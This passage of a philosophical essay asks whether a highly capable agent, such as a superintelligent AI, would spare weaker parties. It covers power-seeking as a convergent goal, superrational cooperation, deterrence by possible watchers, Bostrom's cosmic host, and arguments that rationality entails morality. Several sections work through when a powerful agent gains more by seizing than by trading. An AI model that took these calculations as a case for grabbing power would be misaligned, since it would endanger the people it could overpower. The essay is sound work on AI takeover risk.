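This is a strong objection to predicting what an agent will do by counting the goals it might have had. But an old lady is safe with a decent person because that person cares about her or about doing right. Thorstad doesn't claim that skill at pursuing goals would produce this concern in an agent that lacked it. If his objections succeed, they show that a powerful agent may well have goals that restrain it, but not that an agent without such goals would restrain itself.

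### Absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the sceptics that earlier theorems made narrow assumptions about agents' goals and surroundings, but thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He studies agents that maximise expected utility in decision trees (diagrams of successive choices and chance events). To represent ignorance of an agent's final goals, he uses random utilities that favour no outcome in advance. He finds that power is to some extent a convergent instrumental goal, but that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its final goals.

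For example, suppose one option would let an agent get either apples or bread, and another would let it get either fish or bread. Each offers something the other doesn't, so we can't predict which the agent will choose if we know nothing about its goals. But a third option that would let it get any of the three is never worse than the first, whatever the agent wants, and is better if the agent wants fish most.

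Absolute power resembles the third option on a much larger scale, since an agent that had it could bring about whichever outcome it liked best. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent might still decline such power because the attempt was too risky, or because it cared about how it gained power. Tarsney also doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train dangerous tendencies out of AI systems. But an agent within reach of absolute power has the most to gain by taking control, and other people can scarcely punish or exclude it, so reciprocity and bargaining give it little reason to hold back.

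## Reasons for restraint that do not depend on the weaker party

An agent could have reasons to spare a weaker party that can neither retaliate nor offer anything in return. It may care what agents elsewhere do, and if some of them think as it does, its own choice is evidence about theirs. By sparing the weak, it may therefore learn that others are sparing what it values in places it can't reach. It also can't be sure that nobody stronger is watching, which could give it another reason for restraint.

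### Playing against a near-copy

Suppose Ada plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a near-copy of herself who reasons as she does. They can't communicate, and each wants only to get as many apples as possible for herself. Whatever the copy does, Ada gets more by defecting. But because they reason alike, they will almost certainly make the same choice, so Ada can expect 3 apples if she cooperates and 1 if she defects.

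The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called this kind of reasoning superrationality, in a magazine column first published in June 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one of his games. Twenty people who think alike must each send in the letter C or D without talking to the others. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others send, a player gets $5 more by sending D, but each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D.

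Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren doing the same division problem. A child who works out that 507 divided by 13 is 39 can expect every other child who divides correctly to get 39 too, though she has no effect on their answers. He didn't claim that the players influence each other's choices either.

Superrational players all follow the same rule, but they can still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers twenty people a prize that goes to whoever sends in their name, provided nobody else does. If all twenty send their names, or none do, nobody wins. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) shows that the best rule is for each person to send their name with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that someone wins.

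### Evidential and causal decision theory

Most players are less alike than Ada and her copy. Let c be the probability that the other player chooses as Ada does, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability c and 0 otherwise, which is worth 3c. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability c and 5 otherwise, which is worth c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 4c. Cooperating is worth more if

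3c > 5 − 4c,

so c must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71.

Someone who follows evidential decision theory would act on these figures, because she judges each choice by the payoff she should expect given that she makes it. Someone who follows causal decision theory considers only what her choice would cause. Ada's choice can't affect the copy's, so if she follows causal decision theory, she assigns the same probability, q, to the copy's cooperating whichever choice she makes. Her expected payoff is then higher by 1 + q if she defects, as it was for the grower and her neighbour, so she defects even if c is 1. When the copy also defects and they get 1 each, she will say that the copy was going to defect anyway, and that cooperating would have left her with nothing.

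Philosophers usually discuss this disagreement through Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

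Critics say that evidential reasoning would have people give up useful habits merely because those habits are signs of something bad. In an example from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. The difference arises because a gene causes both the abscesses and an urge to chew. Chewing itself helps. Among carriers of the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. It would be foolish to give up gum to avoid a sign of having the gene.

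Oesterheld answers that someone who decides by studying these statistics learns little about her genes from her decision, because the people in the study presumably chewed just because they felt like it. He also thinks the cases differ in kind, since a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, whereas Ada and her copy choose alike because they reason alike. Some newer decision theories treat the two cases differently and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the copy.

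Istrate cites harsher criticism of people who choose as if everyone else would follow. Robert Frank called this "voodoo causation", and Jon Elster called it a form of magical thinking. These criticisms apply to someone who believes her choice controls strangers' choices, but Ada only needs to believe that her choice is evidence of theirs.

Even an agent who follows causal decision theory would sometimes arrange to cooperate. If Ada knew that someone was going to copy her tonight, she could bind herself now to cooperate tomorrow, and her copy would be bound too. But she can't bind copies that already exist, or agents who independently came to think as she does.

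Even with the same goals and probabilities, an act can be a good means under one theory and not under the other. So even if we know that an agent is extremely good at pursuing its goals, we can't infer that it will cooperate with its copies until we decide which theory is right.

### Agents who will never meet

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that links of this kind between people's choices can give them a reason to help others who will never help them in return. Oesterheld applies the idea to the whole universe, which he thinks is probably large enough to contain a great many agents who reason much as we do.

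He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. With the same effort, she can do either 1 more unit of good by her own standard or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. On a distant planet full of great art and great suffering, someone who cares about art faces the opposite choice. If each helps the other's cause, both causes do far better. Neither needs to check what the other did, just as Ada doesn't need to see her copy's move.

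We should not expect our decisions to correlate closely with those of any particular stranger, and Oesterheld allows that 99.99 per cent of agents may not be correlated with us at all. But if our cooperating makes it one percentage point more likely that each of a billion others cooperates, we can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

A large universe also contains agents who share the suffering reducer's values, and if she compromises, this is evidence that they do too. Suppose there are equally many agents of each kind. Let r be the amount by which her compromising raises the probability that each art lover compromises, and let s be the same for each other suffering reducer. For each pair of one art lover and one suffering reducer, she can expect her cause to gain 100r and lose s. If there are enough pairs, her own sacrifice of 1 hardly matters, and compromise is worthwhile if r is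 more than a hundredth of s. So a weak correlation with the art lovers can be enough, but only if it isn't too weak compared with her correlation with agents who share her values.

Oesterheld doubts that people are correlated only with near-copies of themselves, because an agent can follow evidential decision theory whatever it values. His argument relies on something like the orthogonality thesis, since it requires agents with different goals to reason alike. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an online essay, raises the worry that very different civilisations might use different decision theories, which would make it hard for them to model one another and leave their choices only weakly correlated. We have never observed an alien mind, so the correlation r could be anything from substantial to zero.

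### Who benefits from the compromise

An agent can't gain other agents' cooperation while secretly making an exception for itself. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to follow that rule. If Dennis's reasoning is evidence of anything, it is evidence that they are making exceptions for themselves too.

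What an agent learns from its choice also depends on its reasons for choosing. If Ada cooperates because she accepts superrationality, she learns nothing about what people who reject the idea will choose. If all nineteen other players reject it, she should keep her $5.

The agent must also want something that distant agents can provide. An agent that wants as many apples as possible to exist anywhere could gain if agents on other planets spare orchards. This would not help an agent that wants apples only for itself, because nobody on those planets can send it any.

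Even agents that all accept superrationality need to agree on the same compromise. Istrate describes a game with two equally good ways to cooperate, each worth 5 to both players. If the players choose different ways, one gets 1 and the other gets 2, although both were trying to do what would be best if everyone did it. Coordinating is harder for distant agents, because they can't talk and have to guess what the others value.

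If these conditions hold, Ada may have a reason to spare someone who could never do anything for her. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that an agent may help someone powerless because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position, who think as it does, are helping too. Suppose Ada is far stronger than Ben, and agents elsewhere are far stronger than the people who share Ada's goals. If she spares Ben for superrational reasons, she can expect more of those agents to spare the people who share her goals.

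This reason has gaps where the weak most need protection. Oesterheld recommends a compromise in which cooperators maximise a weighted sum of their goals. Suppose Ben is a cooperator and Ada could evict him from his bakery. If, after weighting, she would gain 2 and he would lose 1, the compromise favours evicting him. The interests of non-cooperators, such as infants and horses, count only if some cooperators care about them.

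### When an agent knows where it stands

Ada's choice is useful evidence about what the other players will do only while she doesn't already know. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who can predict the replies in Hofstadter's game almost perfectly. As Ada posts her C, he tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will send D. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about them, so sending D is worth $5 more whatever she believes about decision theory. If he tells everyone the same sort of thing, nearly everyone defects, and they all earn less than if he had told them nothing.

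A very capable agent is likely to know a lot about the agents around it. It may be able to predict them without consulting its own choice, as the postal worker can. It may also know that it is the most powerful agent. Suppose there are three agents, and each can give up 1 to provide a gain of 3 to the one directly below it. If they all help, the top agent loses 1, the middle one gains 2 and the bottom one gains 3. An agent that was equally likely to be any of them would gain 4/3 on average and would want all of them to help. Once the top agent learns its position, it has nothing to gain by helping, because there is nobody above to help it.

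Some decision theorists think the stronger agent should help anyway. They defend updateless decision theory, under which an agent should do, roughly, what it would have committed to doing before it learned its position. In their standard example, a coin is tossed, and a reliable predictor asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After the coin lands tails, paying just costs you $100.

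An updateless agent pays after losing the coin toss because it would have committed to paying before the toss. In the same way, it would spare those weaker than itself because it might have been one of them, which resembles agreeing to rules behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. This would give a selfish agent an instrumental reason to follow rules that ignore its own advantages. But the case for making a commitment before the toss doesn't show that someone who never made one should pay afterwards. Oesterheld mentions other arguments for updatelessness that would cover such a person, but describes them as non-obvious and not well established. An agent that has known since its first moment that it is the strongest never had a chance to make the bargain in ignorance of its position, so it can reasonably question whether the bargain applies to it.

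Interest in the idea has continued under the name evidential cooperation in large worlds, although the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* says it is not currently a research priority there. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) describes a small test of whether written principles can lead language models to reason in this way. Google's Gemini was easy to steer, even with principles that contained only an updateless decision theory and nothing about aliens. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to steer. Anthropic's tended to fall back on concern for humans, and OpenAI's on concern for suffering. Most of the samples contained only three responses, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that superrational reasoning depends on how an agent was made as well as on how capable it is.

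### Stronger agents that may be watching

An agent that rejects all of these reasons may still worry about someone stronger. A neighbour that seems undefended could be part of a test inside a simulation. A more powerful civilisation might be watching from a distance, or might arrive in a thousand years and want to know how the agent has treated others.

The stronger party could trade for 50 or seize the weaker party's goods for an expected 94. Suppose the rest of its future is worth 10,000 to it and, if it attacks the weaker party, there is a 1 per cent chance that an even stronger agent will take that future away.

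| | Value now | Expected value of its future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| Seize | 94 | 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900 | 9,994 |

The stronger party now does better by trading. Attacking gains it 44, so a chance of punishment above 0.44 per cent is enough to deter it. The argument doesn't require evidential decision theory, because the attack would cause the punishment.

However, a stronger agent might reward the opposite conduct, because it prefers ruthless allies or wants the weaker party out of the way. Suppose there is also a 0.8 per cent chance that a stronger agent will destroy the future of anyone who holds back. Trading is then worth 50 + 9,920 = 9,970, and seizing is once again the better choice. Trading is better only if the chance of being destroyed for seizing exceeds the chance of being destroyed for holding back by more than 0.44 percentage points. It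 is much harder to be confident about that difference than to grant that somebody might be watching.

High enough stakes can also make almost any probability decisive. If the agent's future were worth 10 million, a difference in probability of less than one in 200,000 would be enough. But the same calculation would support obeying any strange command that somebody could connect with a sufficiently terrible punishment. Oesterheld argues that his proposal avoids this problem because a small correlation that applies nearly independently to each of a billion agents makes some extra cooperation almost certain, whereas the threat of a single hidden punisher is probably empty. His arithmetic is right, but whether the correlations exist and whether a rational agent should act on them are also single uncertain questions, and a larger universe doesn't make the answers more certain.

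Greater capability has mixed effects on this argument as well. A more capable agent usually has more to lose and may take remote dangers more seriously, but it is also better at finding out whether anyone is watching. An agent that holds back only because it might be in a simulation will stop holding back if it discovers that it isn't.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2012) left open how uncertainty about other powerful agents would affect what a superintelligent agent does. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft, gives a partial answer. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include advanced alien civilisations, the builders of a simulation we live in, gods, or superintelligent systems that people have yet to create. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because there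 are so many ways one could exist.

Its members might have norms, as countries do, and care whether others follow them. They could influence places they can't reach by predicting how agents there will behave, then favouring or neglecting what those agents care about in places they control. Bostrom concludes that we may have both prudential and moral reasons to follow cosmic norms, and to build superintelligent systems that do too.

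He expects such systems to comply with the norms to the extent that the reasons for doing so are prudential. If the reasons are moral, he says, a system may also need to care about morality for its own sake. He concedes that some of the prudential reasons may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty and might lapse once a civilisation knows more about its situation. So this argument, too, may weaken as an agent learns more.

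*What can we say about the cosmic host* splits Bostrom's argument into five successive assumptions. Rationality must be a useful guide to how alien minds work. At least some civilisations must be able to coordinate at great distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give others a moral or prudential reason to comply, and a superintelligent system must be able to discover what they are. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3 per cent. That exceeds the 0.44 per cent needed in the seizure example, but the comparison assumes that a host meeting all five conditions would be certain to punish attacks on the weak.

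The essay also describes civilisations that would punish nobody. Some might hide because they fear being found, and some might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Others might refuse to interfere on principle.

### Norms about boundaries

In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) argues that distant civilisations would each do better to work out which norms would be widely acceptable to others reasoning about the same question. He thinks it would be inefficient for them to simulate one another and strike separate bargains. He says that working out such norms is roughly what moral philosophers have long been doing.

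Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under such a norm, aliens would need our consent before visiting Earth. Critch expects many kinds of agents to notice boundaries and see why norms about them are useful, so a norm against entering homes uninvited is a more likely candidate than one about following clothing fashions.

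If Critch is right, a norm of this kind would protect Ben better than a bargain based on what he can produce. But Critch doesn't expect it to restrain everyone. People break such norms all the time, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. One reader asked whether a system that ignored the norms would be achieving its goals less well than it could. If so, greater skill should lead it to comply, but otherwise the norms give it no instrumental reason for restraint.

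Other readers doubted that a society of distant civilisations would be so considerate. Wei Dai pointed out that if most civilisations lose control of their AI systems, those systems may make up most of this society. Another reader expected the most aggressive expanders to control the most resources, and a third asked why aliens should need our consent when humans have so little to offer them. This last objection raises the problem of bargaining from strength again, this time between aliens and humans.

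Bostrom acknowledges that cosmic norms might reflect the preferences of host members in proportion to their power or resources. He also describes a case in which failed attempts at alignment usually produce systems with the same goal, and those systems make up most of the host. The host may then want our attempts to fail so that we produce another such system. A superintelligent system that followed the host's norms out of prudence could therefore comply with them fully and still be disastrous for us.

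*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. Fear could give an agent a reason to obey either. The essay suggests some norms that might be widespread, including giving weight to every being that matters morally and preventing extreme suffering. But it suggests them for reflective, cooperative agents that care about the universe as a whole, which excludes an agent that wants only apples.

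### A moral code or a compromise among the strong

*Note on Superrationality* (2020) likens a superrational player to someone who follows Kant's categorical imperative and so acts only on principles that could be laws for everyone. The two are similar, but a superrational player cooperates because she expects to get more of what she wants. She would stop if she learned that the others' choices were independent of hers.

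Her conduct could still be moral in the outward sense, depending on which agents the compromise includes and what they want. Imagine the most powerful agents in the universe each want only apples or only pears. They reason superrationally, keep their agreements and never cross one another's boundaries. They come to a valley where animals live in a forest. The animals can't reason about distant agents, and none of the powerful agents cares what happens to them. The fairest compromise between the apple growers and the pear growers is to clear the forest and divide the land equally.

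## Whether rational agency itself commits an agent to morality

Agents that care only about their own harvests won't protect the animals in that valley. Some philosophers would say these agents make a mistake when they clear the forest, even if they lose nothing by it. On this view, acting immorally is irrational whatever an agent wants, just as believing a contradiction is irrational whatever one would like to be true. If this is right, an agent that reasons well enough would notice the mistake, however powerful the agent is.

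Philosophers in this debate use Kant's distinction between two sorts of "ought". A hypothetical imperative applies to an agent only because of something the agent wants. For example, a grower ought to prune her trees if she wants a good harvest, and if she stops wanting one, she no longer has to prune. A categorical imperative applies whatever the agent wants, and Kant thought moral requirements were of this kind. Richard Carrier, an American writer on history and philosophy, tries to derive moral facts from hypothetical imperatives alone. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard look instead for something that every agent accepts simply by acting.

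### Carrier's argument

Carrier (2025), in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, argues that moral facts do not depend on God, because they follow from what it is to be a rational agent. He has two premises:

1. Moral facts are the imperatives that supersede all other imperatives.
2. For any rational agent, there are always true hypothetical imperatives that supersede all others.

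It follows that there are moral facts for every rational agent.

Carrier defends the first premise by considering rival definitions on which other imperatives sometimes override moral ones. Whenever that happens, the agent ought to do something else. It is then false that the agent ought to follow the "moral" imperative, and a false imperative can't be a moral fact.

To support the second premise, he argues that an agent has no reason to follow an imperative that serves none of the agent's goals. On his account, "she ought to do it" means that she would do it if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without fallacy. He thinks, as the philosopher Philippa Foot did in 1972, that morality is a system of hypothetical imperatives. He says that even Kant's imperatives depend on people wanting to think well of themselves.

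### What would be moral for a paperclip maximiser

Suppose a machine wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and, knowing all the facts, correctly calculates that it could make more by tearing down a hospital for the steel. Its overriding imperative is then to tear the hospital down. By Carrier's first premise, that imperative is a moral fact for the machine, and it would act immorally if it spared the patients.

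Carrier accepts that his definition allows such results. He writes that only evidence can rule out the possibility that nothing but selfishness is moral. In replies to readers of his blog, he adds that his thesis would survive even if the moral facts were different for every individual. This makes the thesis much weaker than its title suggests. It guarantees only that every rational agent has a best thing to do, given what that agent wants. Someone who thinks a brilliant agent could want only paperclips can agree with that. Carrier's facts are objective in the sense that the machine could be wrong about them, for instance by overestimating how much steel the hospital contains. But unlike objective moral facts in the usual sense, they depend on what the machine wants.

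Carrier's defence of the premise also has a gap. It supports the claim that every moral imperative is overriding, which many philosophers would accept, but his conclusion requires the converse, that every overriding imperative is moral. Suppose we define moral imperatives as overriding imperatives that also require concern for others. Carrier's objection to rival definitions doesn't apply to this one, because nothing ever overrides a moral imperative so defined. But the paperclip machine would then have overriding imperatives and no moral ones. Carrier says that whether morality involves concern for others is something to discover, not to settle by definition. By the same standard, he shouldn't use a definition to settle whether there are any moral facts for the machine.

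*Ethics and Theism* (2025), a paper in the same special issue of the journal *Religions*, treats some moral truths as necessary in the same way as 2 + 2 = 4. If that is right, tearing down the hospital could be wrong whatever the machine wants, even if the machine is planning perfectly well.

### Whether being rational is itself a goal

Carrier doesn't think that rational agents could differ this much. He says that every rational agent, by definition, has the goal of being rational. Such an agent will also want to know whether anything is worth preferring, since it would be irrational to disregard preferable things if they exist. He thinks that further goals and virtues follow from these two goals.

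One of Carrier's readers objected that rationality is a method, not a goal. Carrier replied that an agent with any desires needs to be rational to satisfy them reliably, just as a surgeon ought to sterilise her instruments. This is true, but the surgeon sterilises them for the sake of her patients, and the paperclip machine likewise has a reason to think clearly for the sake of paperclips. That reason doesn't give the machine a new final goal that could compete with making paperclips.

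The machine also has a reason to find out what is "worth preferring" if this means what would lead to more paperclips. If it means what is worth preferring regardless of what one wants, the machine would be looking for something Carrier says can't exist, because he denies that any imperative is true independently of an agent's goals.

Carrier (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument in an earlier essay, *The Objective Value Cascade*. It begins with a scene from the film *Serenity*, in which a drug removes all desire from a planet's population and people starve to death at their desks. Carrier concedes that a conscious computer with no desires would be just as inert, but he thinks it would need only one starting value, which is to know whether anything is worth valuing.

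He imagines the computer reasoning as follows. If it stays inert, it will discover nothing. If it investigates, there is, without other information, a 50 per cent chance that it will find something worth pursuing. So it investigates, and to do this well it comes to value knowledge and rationality. Next it compares a world in which it feels satisfied with its life to one in which it never does. The first contains something it would enjoy, so it programs itself to value satisfaction. It then compares living alone with living in company, and living in company with and without compassion. Compassion would let it share other people's joys, so it makes itself compassionate.

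The important step is from knowledge to satisfaction. At that point, the computer values only knowledge, rationality and finding out what is worth valuing, so the better world by its values is the one in which it learns more. Carrier instead judges the worlds by what the computer would prefer once it was living in them. By that standard, a computer could just as well make itself love pebbles, since it would then be very happy on a beach. But an agent normally judges a change to its goals by its current goals, as Bostrom pointed out about apples and pears.

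Even if every step worked, the argument concerns a computer that starts with no settled goal and wants to find one, unlike the paperclip machine, which has a settled goal and no reason to look for another. Carrier comes close to accepting that this difference matters when he says that artificial general intelligence might be one of the extremely rare exceptions to his conclusions about virtue, and that anyone building it should take great care over its starting values.

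### Compassion, honesty and agents who can rewrite their emotions

Carrier also claims that compassion and honesty, moderated by reasonableness, serve every agent best in every possible world, including agents who can rewrite all their emotional responses at will. His main argument doesn't require this claim, but if it were true, it would directly answer the question about conduct.

Part of his case is a claim from game theory that the best strategy in any society is a modified tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives defectors but gives up on those who keep defecting. But no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every opponent, and this one fails to exploit unconditional cooperators.

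He also argues that someone who becomes the sort of person she hates must hate herself, unless she deceives herself about what she is like. This is a good argument against a thief who despises thieves, but it doesn't apply to an agent who merely dislikes being robbed. A chess player dislikes losing pieces, but she doesn't think that players who capture pieces are contemptible, so she can capture her opponent's without self-deception.

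Carrier also cites research finding that psychopaths are discontented. He attributes this to their inability to enjoy compassion and good relationships, and to their tendency to act irrationally against their own interests. But the evidence comes from people who can't choose their emotions. A more capable agent would be less likely to ruin its own plans on impulse, and if it could rewrite its emotions, it could make itself content without being kind.

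Suppose an agent that can choose its own emotions lives among ten people, six of them happy and four miserable. Each joy it shares is worth 1 to it, and each misery −1. If it shares everyone's feelings, it gets 6 − 4 = 2. If it shares only their joys, it gets 6. If it also makes itself enjoy their misery, it gets 10. An agent that chose its emotions for pleasure would therefore have no reason to stop at ordinary compassion, and if it enjoyed everything, it would have no reason to relieve anybody's pain. Other people might shun such an agent if they understood it, but its conduct would then depend again on whether they could discover what it was like and whether it needed them.

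In his replies to readers, Carrier allows that some agents, such as the hostile machines in the *Terminator* films, might be unable to reach any peaceful arrangement, in which case "total war is the only rational response". He thinks this could happen only in bizarre circumstances, because rational agents can almost always negotiate. But the stronger party in the seizure example could also have negotiated, and it attacked because it expected to gain more by attacking than by trading. By Carrier's first premise, if it wanted nothing besides that gain, it would have been morally obliged to attack.

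### Gewirth's argument from the needs of agents

Gewirth's argument, which he first set out in *Reason and Morality* (1978), relies on what agents need in order to act at all. It doesn't require them to want compassion or satisfaction.

Gewirth begins by observing that an agent acts for a purpose, which she must regard as good in some sense. He means only that she thinks it worth achieving, as a burglar thinks it worth getting into a house. She needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that freedom here means controlling one's actions through informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes the basic conditions of action, such as life, health and food. It also includes not losing what one has through theft or broken promises, and having the education, income and self-esteem that enable people to do more.

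From there, Gewirth argues that any agent, such as Ada, must accept each of the following statements:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Ada has to accept the last statement because her only ground for claiming rights is that she is an agent with purposes, and Ben is one too. If Ada robs him, she violates a right she is committed to recognising. The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld explains that Gewirth calls such a principle "dialectically necessary", meaning that an agent who rejects it contradicts the fact that she is an agent.

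This would achieve far more than Gauthier's bargain. It would protect Ben even if he had nothing to offer and couldn't defend himself. It would also protect children, because Gewirth includes anyone who can be expected to act for purposes in the future. Ada would even have to help Ben get food if he couldn't get it himself and she could help without a comparable loss to herself.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gewirth tries to prove that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that they actually have them. This would be enough for the question about conduct, because an agent that couldn't consistently deny Ben's rights would be making a mistake by robbing him, even if rights didn't exist independently of what agents must think.

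### From "I must claim" to "others may claim"

What Ada means by a right is a problem for the argument. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth says that the rights Ada claims are at first only prudential, because she claims them to serve her own purposes. They become moral when she admits that all other agents have them too.

Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, sets out Gewirth's proof that an agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being. If an agent, Ada, denies that other people ought not to interfere with her freedom and well-being, she accepts that they may interfere, and so that it is permissible for her not to have freedom and well-being. But she has already said that she must have them, so she seems to contradict herself.

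Ada can say that she must have her freedom, and fight anyone who tries to take it, without claiming that they do wrong by trying. By "must" she may mean only that she needs it. A chess player uses the word this way when she says that she must keep her queen, meaning that she will lose without it. She will do her best to stop her opponent from taking it, but she knows the rules allow him to and doesn't think he ought to hold back.

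We could still let Ada call her demand for freedom and well-being a right, on the ground that it serves her purposes. Ben can then make the same demand on the same ground, and Ada must admit that his reason is as good as hers. To be consistent, she must accept that every agent has a reason to claim freedom and well-being for itself. But that doesn't give her a reason to grant Ben's claim, because granting it wouldn't serve her purposes.

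So Gewirth faces a dilemma. If a right is something that others have reason to respect regardless of what they want, then Ada can't claim rights for herself as an agent and deny them to Ben. But needing something doesn't show that she has a right to it in this sense. If a right is only a demand that serves the person who makes it, Ada's need gives her a reason to make the demand, but Ben's need gives him a reason to make his own, and neither has to yield to the other.

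Gewirth's defenders deny that he makes this mistake. Beyleveld (1991) reconstructed the argument, classified the criticisms of it and argued that the resistance to it came from misunderstanding its method. A more cautious defender might start from the claim that Ada ought to defend her own freedom. This seems hard for her to deny, but it generalises only to the claim that each agent ought to defend its own. The argument reaches morality only if Ada also has some obligation regarding Ben's freedom, which she hasn't yet accepted.

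The claim that agents must value their own freedom also has exceptions. Suppose a machine wants there to be as many apples as possible and doesn't care who grows them. If its owner plans to replace it with a machine that would grow more apples, it can welcome this interference with its freedom.

### Korsgaard on taking the means to one's ends

Most philosophers think it is obvious that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and argue only about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), first published in 1997, Korsgaard asks what makes even this requirement binding. She concludes that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends.

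Suppose Ada means to pick the last of her apples before a frost, so she has to get up at four. When the alarm goes off, she stays in bed. She seems to have failed to take the means to her end. But if her end is whatever she wants most at the time, then at four o'clock her end is to stay warm, and staying in bed achieves it. On this account, she could go wrong only by being mistaken about the facts. The rule that she should take the means to her ends then doesn't seem to guide her, because she can't knowingly break it.

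Korsgaard's *How We Can Be Free* (2024) distinguishes wanting an end from willing it. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which includes setting oneself to take the means. Someone who has willed to save the harvest therefore has a reason to get up even if she would rather sleep. Korsgaard adds that someone who has no reason to will an end has no reason to take the means to it. So anyone who accepts that there are instrumental reasons must also accept that there are reasons for having some ends and not others.

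This is a good objection to the idea that instrumental rationality just means following one's strongest desire. But Ada could be committed to her harvest because she has made a plan, without thinking that reason required her to make it. An expected-utility maximiser can also fall short of its own standard. If it values the harvest more than an hour of warmth, staying in bed is a worse choice by that standard, whatever it feels like doing at four o'clock.

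Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, doubts that choosing something always involves endorsing it. People can show what he calls cleverness in pursuing ends they don't believe are worth pursuing. A man who thinks he should give up gambling may still be ingenious at finding the money for it.

Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* questions whether there is an instrumental norm at all. It argues that a genuine norm must be one that agents can reasonably be expected to follow and can also break, and that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions. Ada, for example, can't knowingly break a rule that requires her to pursue whatever she now wants most. She can break a rule that requires her to pursue whatever she wanted last night, but it is unclear why she should follow that one if she has changed her mind. If Finlay is right, Korsgaard can't use the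 instrumental norm to show that there are other norms. A machine could still be extremely good at getting apples, because a skill doesn't require a norm that commands its use.

### From acting to valuing humanity

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard argues that the categorical imperative binds agents in the same way as the instrumental principle, because both follow from what it is to act. Drawing on Kant, she argues that a rational will can't regard anything outside itself as making its decisions. But to will something is to try to cause it, and causes operate according to laws, so the will must have a law of its own. If that law can't depend on any outside condition, such as a desire or a divine command, it can require only that the agent act on principles that could be laws for everyone.

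Philosophers call this approach constitutivism. A constitutivist tries to derive norms from what action or agency is, much as we can derive standards for houses from what a house is. A house has to give shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, whether or not anyone has made a rule against leaks.

Even if an agent must have a law, it does not follow that the law must be moral, as Korsgaard herself says in her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. If Ada's law is to act on the desire of the moment, she will behave like what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton. If it covers the interests of her whole life, she will be some sort of egoist. It is the moral law only if it covers every rational being.

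Korsgaard tries to close this gap by asking how we decide which desires to act on. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason. To answer, they need some idea of who they are, which she calls a practical identity. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because she sees herself as a psychiatrist. Someone who sees herself as the steward of her own interests will have an egoist's reasons.

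People have different practical identities and can give some of them up, but Korsgaard argues that we all need at least one to have any reasons at all, because we are reflective animals. If Ada takes her reasons as a psychiatrist or a grower seriously, she must also take seriously the human need for a practical identity, on which those reasons depend. Korsgaard finds a simpler form of this argument in Kant. We take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. In her words, "the value of humanity itself is implicit in every human choice".

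An egoist might accept this and conclude only that she must value her own humanity. She could admit that Ben has to value his, just as she could admit that he has to claim his own rights. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so Ben's reasons can be reasons for Ada too. But an egoist can understand why Ben wants his apples and treat this merely as information about what he will do.

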